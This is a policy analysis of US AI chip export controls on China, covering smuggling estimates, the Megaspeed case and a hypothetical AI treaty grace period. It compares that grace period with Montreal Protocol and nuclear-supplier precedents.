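*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of tests for all models, because each test reflects the period in which it was written. A test that was hard for older models may no longer distinguish between the newest ones. Benchmark comparisons also cover only released models, and American companies may have stronger ones in-house.

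The public leaderboard Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gave the leading American model 1,503 points in March 2026 and the leading Chinese one 1,464. The article treats this as a gap of less than three per cent, but a difference in Arena points is easier to understand as a win rate:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

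People would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a small lead for a country with about seven times as much AI computing power as China.

### Why the models lag less than the chips

Better algorithms explain part of the difference. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If the best Chinese developer had one-seventh of its American rival's computing power, roughly the ratio between the two countries, it would need nearly three halvings, or almost two years, to match today's leading model.

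The wait would be shorter if the Chinese developer's own computing power kept growing. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, and with the better algorithms, the Chinese developer would catch up with today's leader in about ten months, compared with an actual lag of three or four months.

Several things could explain the remaining gap between this rough model and the measured lag. A national total is a poor guide to a single training run, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, while Chinese developers can concentrate theirs on training. Chinese developers also make their own discoveries. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to new designs, including a different method of handling long texts and a more efficient way to use only part of the model at a time.

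Anthropic and OpenAI offer another explanation. They have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. She Zongming replies that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even after the American companies had strengthened their defences. This is evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation, but it does not show how much Moonshot or others gained from it earlier.

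Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Other companies report more success. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

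Benchmarks may also understate the effect of a chip shortage, because companies need chips after training to serve users and run experiments. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how many people and businesses they can supply.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of chips being diverted from legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of Chinese vendors reselling chips by the quantity each was likely to sell. Across many simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers, the median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second. Combining the two gave an estimate of 660,000.

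Epoch AI's estimate of how much is smuggled depends most on the share that investigators detect. It assumed they detect about a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are lower, but each falls within Epoch AI's range of estimates for the same period.

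| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three groups' estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS method.

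The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The accusations have not yet been proved in court.

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs offices can disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording a different country of origin, but the size and direction of this difference are what smuggling through Malaysia would produce.

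*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities and to shipments through South-East Asia. So some buyers are public institutions whose records outsiders can read.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed investigation

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which were generally legal to use before the November 2026 rule. A Reuters article carried by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the new rule would affect China much more than blacklisting a single company.

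The company that officials had considered blacklisting was Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that US authorities suspect of diverting chips. It rents out computing power at data centres in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's inspectors found equipment at its sites equivalent to about 86,000:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

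Most of the missing chips were probably Blackwells, so together they would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's whole Horinger site. But the gap between imports and inventory does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a dispute with Commerce over Megaspeed, said that four agencies had favoured putting the company on a trade blacklist but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not done so. Koren thought the Megaspeed scandal had weakened the argument for selling chips to China, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had championed.

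A Chinese company that rents restricted chips in Malaysia or buys smuggled ones at home gets computing power that the controls on direct sales were meant to deny it.

### What the controls caused

Prices are good evidence that the controls have reduced supply. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that much if they could get equivalent Chinese chips or buy the American ones normally.

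The controls have also slowed Chinese chipmaking. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process TSMC uses to make Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. China would probably have trailed TSMC even without the controls, since TSMC had a long head start, but access to the machines would have removed one obstacle.

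Chinese AI companies also have less money than American ones, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI is 23 times larger in the United States than in China, and Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The effects of the controls and of having less money are hard to separate, because a company with too few chips serves fewer customers and then has less revenue to attract investors.

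Software also holds China back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Beijing has also limited purchases of the H200 chips that Washington licensed. Earlier US controls gave Beijing more reason to want Chinese suppliers, but the United States did not directly cause either problem.

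Electricity works in China's favour. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a rapid expansion of Chinese power supply that could help narrow the gap. Plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but it does not replace chips that a company cannot obtain.

### Whether the controls preserve a lead or speed up Chinese production

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power still decides who leads. Egan writes that a country with more of it can train the most advanced systems, run more experiments and serve more users, and that these advantages reinforce one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, those chips would cost $75 billion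 to $90 billion, so price might have limited such purchases even under looser rules.

Critics reply that scarcity gives Chinese companies a reason to build what they used to buy. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, and Huawei can then fix them and design better hardware. Epoch AI says this cycle is possible but still at an early stage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Analysts cited in the Tom's Hardware article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to dominate the domestic market.

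A rising market share is ambiguous evidence, though, because Huawei can gain share either when its chips improve or when American ones disappear from the market. In the second case, its customers may have less computing power than before. China was also subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls did not create the policy of self-supply, but they probably made private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek more willing to cooperate with it.

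Epoch AI's production estimates favour the supporters' argument through 2028, because Chinese factories cannot replace the missing American chips. After 2030, larger memory factories and better software could make the critics' argument much stronger. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, uses an economic model to reach a related conclusion. Export controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently, because more actors want to acquire it as the cost of copying it falls. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences against misuse.

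### What the lag would justify

China's shortage of chips could support a request for more time to build. If a treaty froze each country's data centres at their current size, for example, China would be locked into a small share of the world's computing power, partly because of another member's export policy. It could reasonably ask for room to expand first. American negotiators could answer that China's lower spending and its own import restrictions also contributed to the gap, and that the United States should not have to compensate for either.

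The same shortage of computing power is a poor reason to delay safety duties. A treaty might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These tasks need skilled staff, but usually far less computing power than training the model did. A company that can train a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro can probably carry them out, and if it lacked computing power for testing, other treaty members could supply it.

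When the risks arrive also depends on China's models rather than its chips. If the best Chinese model is three months behind the leading American one, it will have most of the American model's dangerous abilities three months later. A five-year delay in safety duties, like the one between 2028 and 2033 in the earlier example, would be about twenty times as long as that lag.

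## Where a grace period for China would conflict with the controls

Whether extra time for China would clash with the export controls depends on which duties China could postpone and what it was promised in the meantime. Consider an invented agreement, which no government has proposed, with the United States, China and most other countries as members. It imposes two duties from 1 January 2028:

- Each member registers every data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 or more H100s and admits inspectors to it.
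- No developer on a member's territory may train a model with more than 10^27 operations.

China has five extra years, until 1 January 2033. The figures are arbitrary, although 10^27 is ten times the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights.

Negotiators could write a grace period that delays only registration and inspection, gives China a later or looser training cap, or adds a promise that other members will supply technology or money.

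### Permission to build and access to the means of building

A grace period lets a country do something that other treaty members may no longer do, but it doesn't give that country access to chips. China's access to American chips depends on US export licences, which the US government could withhold even if a treaty granted China a grace period.

The training cap shows how far apart the two can be. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate per chip, a developer would need the following times to reach 10^27 operations.

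| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The most a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence | 760 | About 105 years |
| H200s delivered to ByteDance in August 2026 | 10,000 | About 8 years |
| H200 export ceiling if US users had received one million | 500,000 | About 2 months |
| Huawei's estimated output for 2026 | 880,000 | About 1 month |

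Any one developer could do less than the last two rows show, because many companies would share those chips. The grace period is also useful only for runs above the cap. A run of 10^28 operations, finished in 100 days, would take about 2.9 million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. The grace period would become more useful as Chinese factories improved or Washington approved more exports.

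| What China gets | Do the controls contradict it in law? | Effect of the controls in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Later registration and inspection | No | Mostly none |
| A later or looser training cap | No | Chinese developers can use it only as far as their chips allow |
| A firm promise of chips | Yes, if Washington refuses the licences | China gets nothing until the licences arrive |
| A promise to try to help | Probably not | The help may never arrive |
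| Money | No | China can spend it, but not on chips that Washington will not license |

### Later registration and inspection

If China accepted the training cap in 2028 and took extra time only for registration and inspection, it could use all five years without any exporter breaking US law, because US export rules do not require the Chinese government to register anything.

The grace period would give Chinese companies less privacy if they bought American chips than if they used Huawei's. Exporters applying under the January 2026 policy must describe the security of the receiving building and list certain remote users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what they certify. Washington would therefore learn in 2028 some of what the operator of an H200 data centre in Hangzhou could withhold from the treaty's inspectors until 2033.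 If the data centre used Huawei chips instead, the operator would not have to disclose this information to Washington either.

Chinese companies' data centres abroad could miss out on China's grace period and still face US chip restrictions. The hypothetical agreement assigns duties by territory, so Germany would have to register an Alibaba data centre in Frankfurt in 2028. US chip controls depend on ownership, so the same site would also be subject to the restrictions on China.

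The delay would also disadvantage the United States. Inspectors counting chips in Chinese data centres would provide a much better check on smuggling than today's very uncertain estimates. With no inspections until 2033, BIS would have to keep relying on those estimates.

### A later or looser cap

Delaying the training cap for China would allow training that the export controls are meant to prevent. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says its restrictions on data centres will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The hypothetical agreement would let the same companies train models of any size until 2033.

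The grace period and the export controls have conflicting aims, but everyone could comply with both. The agreement would not require anyone to sell chips to China, and the US rules do not prohibit a Chinese developer from training a large model on Huawei chips.

A looser cap, such as 2 × 10^27 operations for China and 10^27 for everyone else, would work in much the same way, but it could also provoke Washington. In its January rule, BIS wrote that the conditions on H200 sales were partly meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States in a way that harms US security. If American developers had to stop at 10^27 while Chinese developers continued, BIS could cite this aim to justify refusing licences that it now grants. China might then have less access to chips than before it signed, despite its higher cap.

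### A promise of technology or money

US law and the treaty could directly conflict only if the treaty promised China access to technology. For example, if the United States promised that China could buy 200,000 H200-class chips a year and BIS then refused the license applications, the refusals would be lawful under US law but would put the United States in breach of the treaty.

Softer wording would avoid the breach. If members only had to take "every practicable step", as in the Montreal Protocol, American officials could argue that selling advanced chips to a military rival was not practicable. This wording would be compatible with the controls largely because China might receive nothing under it.

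Beijing's public complaints are about access to chips. In June 2026, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian was asked about Washington's closing of chip "loopholes" and urged Washington to stop discriminating against China, according to the Xinhua report *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). Beijing might therefore value a reliable supply of chips more than a later deadline.

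Giving China money would raise fewer legal problems, because export licences cover goods, software and technology, not contributions to a treaty fund. China could use the money to train inspectors, test models or protect weights from theft. But it could also buy chips from Huawei, and American taxpayers would then be supporting an industry that their government is trying to hold back, so Congress would probably insist on restrictions on how the money is spent.

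### A cap based on installed computing power

The hypothetical agreement limits the size of each training run. Negotiators might prefer to limit each country's total stock of chips, since chips are easier for inspectors to count than the operations in a training run. But a limit on stocks requires a baseline from which to calculate each country's limit, and US controls have already affected China's baseline.

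Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of 2028 the United States has chips equal to 80 million H100s and China has 10 million, but would have had 20 million without the controls. If the agreement froze both stocks on that date, China would have one-eighth of the American total instead of one-quarter. The freeze would also make the loss permanent, because even if Washington lifted every export control in 2030, China could not install more computing power without breaking the treaty.

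Giving China a later baseline would solve that problem but create another. For example, the agreement might measure China's stock at the start of 2033 while the American limit stayed at 80 million.

| China's baseline date | Chips added each year, 2028–2032 | China's permanent limit | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | None counted | 10 million | 12.5% |
| 2033 | 4 million | 30 million | 37.5% |
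| 2033 | 8 million | 50 million | 62.5% |

If China doubled the pace at which it added chips, its permanent limit would rise by 20 million. Every chip added before 2033 would count toward setting that limit, so China would have reason to smuggle more chips, buy weak ones and keep obsolete ones running. The Montreal Protocol's baselines for developing countries created a milder form of this problem, which the treaty limited by capping use per head.

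The United States would have the opposite incentive. Each H200 that BIS licensed before 2033 would permanently raise China's limit, whereas today each licensed chip adds only to a stock that wears out. BIS would therefore have a stronger reason to refuse licenses, and the grace period could lead China to build faster and the United States to withhold more chips.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips in storage, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, and chips that Chinese companies rent in South-East Asia. If the treaty assigned rented chips to the country where they were located, Malaysia's limit would include computing power that Chinese developers were using.

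A cap on each training run avoids the baseline problem, because 10^27 operations is the same limit for every country. It does not remove the inequality in chips, so a country with eight times as many could still run more experiments and serve more customers.

### How a refused licence could excuse a missed duty

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries' capacity to comply depends on the help they receive. If the invented agreement copied that clause and its procedure, the export controls would give China a ready-made defence:

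1. Between 2028 and 2032, American companies apply to sell China chips and other technology that the treaty promised, and BIS refuses some of the applications.
2. Late in 2032, China notifies the treaty's secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps but cannot meet its duties in 2033 because the help was inadequate.
3. Until the members meet and decide what to do, nobody can start a non-compliance case against China.
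4. If the members decide by consensus, China can prolong the delay by withholding its agreement.

China would have good evidence. Each refusal would be a dated decision by a government that had promised to help.

The United States could answer that Beijing also kept American chips out, as it did with most of the H200s that Washington licensed in 2026. The treaty's members would then have to work out which government caused the shortage, and each government could produce records to blame the other.

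The second answer is that nobody needs advanced chips to obey a training cap. A refrigerator factory could not stop using CFCs until it had a substitute, so the Montreal clause linked the duty to technology the factory lacked. An AI developer can comply by not starting the training run. This answer seems logically right to me, but a treaty body has to apply the treaty's text, and a clause copied from Montreal would link all of China's duties to technology in general.

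A narrower clause could cover only the tools China would need to comply, such as tamper-evident seals, monitoring software and equipment for protecting model weights. Some of these might still fall under the export controls, since the United States restricts some encryption technology. But refusals would be rarer, and it would be easier to judge whether a refusal had prevented China from complying.

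The danger would remain without the clause if the treaty still contained a firm promise of chips. Under customary treaty law, a state can suspend its obligations in response to another party's material breach. China could argue that a long refusal to license the chips was such a breach and suspend the training cap.

### Developing countries on the diversion list

Other countries besides China could also qualify for leniency and still need licences. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are all Article 5 parties under the Montreal Protocol, and in November 2026 BIS named all five as countries with a high risk of diversion.

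Suppose the invented agreement gave every Article 5 party until 2033 to comply. A Malaysian company planning a data centre with 20,000 H100s could leave it unregistered for five years, which would save some paperwork and an inspection, but the company would still need a US licence to import the chips.

An American competitor in Malaysia would do much better, because the licence requirement exempts US-based companies. If the training cap followed territory, an American developer could import chips into Malaysia without a licence and train a model there in 2029 that it could not legally train in Texas. A Chinese developer could rent the same site only if its supplier had a licence. Leniency intended for Malaysia would therefore mainly benefit American companies, and it would weaken the cap on both American and Chinese developers.

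The delay might also lead BIS to tighten its policy, because five years without registration or inspection would make it harder to detect chips being diverted from these countries to China.

### What a president could promise under US law

The Export Control Reform Act would allow a president to approve chip sales to China under a treaty but would not require it. The Act's statement of policy, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lists carrying out "obligations and commitments under international agreements" as one purpose of export controls. The statement also says that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology.

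The next section, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, requires the President to maintain that leadership and to prohibit "unauthorized technology transfers", particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat. A licence is an authorisation, so licensed sales to China remain possible. The U.S. Code also provides for exceptions to licence requirements where they further the Act's objectives. The Act does not rank those objectives, so a president could cite the one about international agreements to deliver chips under a treaty, and a successor could cite the one about leadership to stop.

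Recent decisions show how freely presidents can use this discretion. By Pillsbury's dates, BIS put the H200 policy into effect 38 days after President Trump announced it. BIS did not have to seek public comment first because the Act exempts such rules.

A president has also traded an export control for a Chinese concession. In September 2025 BIS expanded its Entity List restrictions to cover companies at least half owned by listed firms. The administration then agreed to pause the expansion for a year in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals (Jaffe, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, 2026). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) set the pause to end on 9 November 2026 unless the agency extended it. This is a precedent for bargaining over controls, but the pause was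 for one year, and the hypothetical grace period would have to last five.

A treaty approved by the Senate would be a stronger commitment than a presidential announcement, but it still might not help a company whose application BIS had refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations bind the United States internationally, but US courts cannot enforce them unless Congress passes legislation to carry them out. A clause requiring governments to "facilitate access" to technology would probably be such an obligation.

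### Why treaty status would not take China out of D:5

China could sign an AI treaty as a developing country and remain in Country Group D:5, because its place there depends on the 1989 arms embargo. China has had favourable treatment under the Montreal Protocol since 1991, and the embargo has stayed in place throughout.

Countries leave D:5 when their embargoes end. The National Law Review's *BIS Amends EAR to Update Military Arms Embargo Status* describes how Vietnam, Sri Lanka, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire left after the State Department removed them from its embargo provisions in September 2016 and BIS then updated its list to match. An AI treaty could lead to China's removal from D:5 only if it led a president or Congress to end the arms embargo, which would be a far larger concession than extra time on data centres.

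Leaving D:5 would not be enough to free China from chip licensing. China is also in D:1 and D:4, whose members generally need licences for advanced chips, and BIS can name a destination directly, as it does with Macau. China also doesn't need to leave D:5 to get better access, since BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 while China was still on the list. The licensing policy for particular chips therefore matters more to a treaty negotiator than China's country group.

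### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

China has already challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO), in a case known as DS615. It requested consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO dispute, on 12 December 2022, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

Two of China's claims challenge the core of the controls. Both rely on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Article I requires a member that gives an advantage to exports bound for one country to give the same advantage to like exports bound for every other member. Article XI bars most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. The United States, the European Union and Japan successfully used Article XI against China's own limits on rare-earth exports.

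A licence policy that depends on the destination looks like a clear breach of GATT's Article I, but Jaffe found no ruling that settles whether it is one. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences in 1949, GATT members rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1. They relied on the security exception and did not examine Article I.

That exception, Article XXI, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in listed circumstances. The United States maintains that no outsider can judge whether such action is necessary. In a letter accepting Taiwan's request to join the consultations, the American ambassador, Pagán (2023), wrote that national security issues "are not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes. A spokesperson for the trade representative had already called the WTO "not the appropriate forum", according to TechNode's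 *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

WTO panels have disagreed since 2019. They leave members wide freedom to define their security interests, but they check whether a listed circumstance exists and whether the measure is a plausible way to protect the interest. For the chip controls, two circumstances matter most:

- **An emergency in international relations.** In 2022, panels rejected this defence for US tariffs on steel and aluminium and for US labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel looked for a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. The United States would find that harder to prove if it had just signed a major AI treaty with China.
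- **Trade that supplies a military establishment, directly or indirectly.** Jaffe thinks this argument is more promising, partly because Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips. No panel has yet decided how far it extends to ordinary commercial chips. China could point out that BIS now considers applications to sell H200s to civilian companies, which suggests that officials think they can separate civilian buyers from military ones.

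Jaffe calls the whole case a close call. No panel had taken it up when he wrote, more than three years after China's request. Even a Chinese victory might change little, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no members, and leave the ruling without binding force. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States has blocked appointments to that body for six years.

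China therefore could not rely on WTO rules to get access that an AI treaty had left out. American negotiators might also ask for a security exception like Article XXI in the AI treaty itself. If that exception let each member decide what its own security required, BIS could refuse to license chips that the treaty had promised, and the United States could deny that it had violated the treaty.

### Whether a frontier developer should get extra time

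The case against any grace period for China is that the harm from AI may arise differently from ozone loss. Ozone loss depended on the total amount of CFCs released, so cuts by most countries helped even while China continued to release them. The danger from advanced AI may depend much more on the most capable model anyone builds. BIS's November rule mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and weaponised disinformation, and one exempt developer could create those risks for everyone. A training cap that leaves out one of the two leading countries might do little more than determine which of them develops dangerous capabilities first.

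Chinese training runs could also grow a great deal during a five-year grace period. If they began at 10^27 operations in 2028 and doubled in size every year, they would reach 32 times the cap by 2033. A run of that size, finished in 100 days, would need about 9.4 million H100s. That is far beyond China's present means, but Epoch AI's optimistic scenario has Huawei making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. American developers would have to stay under the cap in the meantime, which would give them strong reason to press their government to withdraw from the treaty.

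China also doesn't need a grace period for the reason that refrigerator makers did. Its best developers are about three months behind the American leaders, and they already have the technology they need to obey a cap.

Supporters of a grace period can reply that a treaty without China would not restrain Chinese developers, so a binding date of 2033 would be better than none. China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until the parties created the fund, and it eventually ended its CFC use. Supporters can also argue that a grace period would be fairer, because American developers may train models above 10^27 before the cap begins and would presumably keep them, while a Chinese developer a few months behind would lose its chance to catch up.

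The fairness argument supports a delay of months rather than years. The argument about membership is stronger, but it depends on China refusing to join on equal terms, which is uncertain because China accepted earlier dates than India under the Kigali Amendment. I find the case against extra time convincing for the training cap and for inspections of the largest data centres. It is weaker for registering smaller sites, where a delay of a year or two would add much less risk.

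The export controls reduce both the danger of a grace period and its value to Beijing as a reason to sign. As long as the controls keep China short of chips, Chinese developers cannot go far beyond the cap, even with extra years to comply. If Chinese factories overcome the shortage, the extra years become a real inducement, but granting them also becomes much riskier for the United States.

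## Treaties that promised technology while exporters withheld it

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons already promise their members access to peaceful technology, but groups of exporting countries have for decades restricted what some of those members can buy. The dispute over nuclear exports has lasted the longest, and China has been on both sides of it, as a critic of export controls and as a supplier.

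### Two classes of state in the nuclear treaty

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), available from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it built a bomb later.

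The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on their weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

China therefore has lighter duties under this treaty, as it does under the Montreal Protocol, but here it has them because it was ahead of most countries. An AI treaty that sorted countries by their capability on a fixed date would put China in the same group as the United States.

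In return for the non-nuclear countries' commitments, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and members undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The article sets no quantities, prices or dates. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards apply. Suppliers can therefore cite Article III when they refuse a sale, even if the buyer claims a right to it under Article IV.

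### The suppliers' extra conditions

In 1974, India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device containing plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Seven supplier countries began meeting in London the next year. Their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, including China's. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) explains that the group's guidelines are voluntary. Members change them by consensus, and each government writes them into its own law and decides on its own exports.

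Suppose a German company applies to sell a specialised pump to a factory in Egypt. German officials would check whether the pump suits its declared purpose, whether the buyer has a record of secret purchasing, and whether Egypt's own controls would stop the buyer from passing it on. If France had already refused the same sale, Germany would consult France before deciding, so that a buyer couldn't try one exporter after another until one agreed.

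In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made safeguards on all of a country's nuclear activities a condition of most nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists exceptions for exports essential to the safe running of existing facilities and for contracts signed by 3 April 1992. The rule changed little for most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had accepted these safeguards when they joined, but it restricted exports to India, Pakistan and Israel, which had not joined. It resembled the ozone treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, except that the suppliers adopted it themselves. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed the policy at their 1995 conference, according to a history by the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

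Other conditions affect countries that have kept every promise in the treaty. The treaty does not require an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider powers, but a country must have one to buy technology for enriching uranium. Since 1994 the group's members have also promised to approve an export only if they are satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. Treaty membership alone does not satisfy them, because Iraq was a member when it diverted imported dual-use goods to a secret weapons programme.

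### Developing countries' complaints

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, regularly invokes Article IV at the treaty's conferences. It did so "once more", in its own words, in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019) and again in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026).

In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry asserts a right to a full national fuel cycle, including enrichment, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for bombs. Article IV covers the "production" of nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment, so Iran and the suppliers can each claim that the text supports them.

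How much legitimate trade the controls prevent is also disputed. Reitmann cites European Union figures for 2022, when export controls of every kind covered 2 per cent of the EU's exports and governments refused 0.04 per cent:

0.04% ÷ 2% = 2% of controlled exports refused

China rejects this kind of defence. In its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024), China's foreign ministry argues that the controlled part of trade consists of the cutting-edge equipment that poorer countries need most, and that most refusals fall on developing countries. The paper gives no figures for the claim about refusals, but refusal rates, for these goods as for chips, leave out sellers who never apply for a licence.

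China also cites a UN report for specific examples of undue restrictions, but Reitmann finds no evidence in the same report that controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. A list of blocked exports could support the complaint without showing which refusals were unjustified. The suppliers say that nearly all their refusals under the guidelines concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

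The dispute did not stop the treaty from becoming almost universal. The latest country to join was Palestine in 2015, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). That was forty years after the suppliers first met. India had already refused to sign before the suppliers' group existed, because it objected to the treaty's division of countries into two classes.

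It is harder to rule out that withholding technology affected compliance. Iran defends its enrichment programme, which has been at the centre of a long dispute over its compliance, by arguing that it faces discrimination. But suppliers began controlling dual-use goods only in response to Iraq's violations.

Export controls have not been the main source of division at the treaty's conferences. In its *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), China's foreign ministry asked the 2026 conference to oppose using export controls "as a tool for decoupling". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference ended without an agreed document mainly because of a sentence about Iran. They attribute the 2022 failure to disagreement over a Ukrainian nuclear plant under Russian occupation, and the 2015 failure to disagreement over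 a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

### The exception for India

India's case shows that suppliers can change how they treat a country without amending the treaty. India first tested a nuclear device seven years after the treaty's cut-off date, so the treaty classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Reclassifying it would take an amendment approved by a majority of all treaty members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the IAEA's board. To change their own treatment of India, the suppliers needed only a decision by their group, which then had 45 members.

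In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to cooperate on civil nuclear energy. The 1992 rule blocked this, so the United States spent three years seeking a waiver for India. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the final meeting in Vienna in September 2008, where Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led a push to end the trade if India conducted another nuclear test and to bar transfers of the most sensitive technologies. India demanded an exemption without such terms.

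Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest against the waiver. They gave way after slight changes to the text and a statement by India's foreign minister repeating the country's voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. One diplomat told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured". The group adopted the waiver by consensus, and its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) lists China among the participants.

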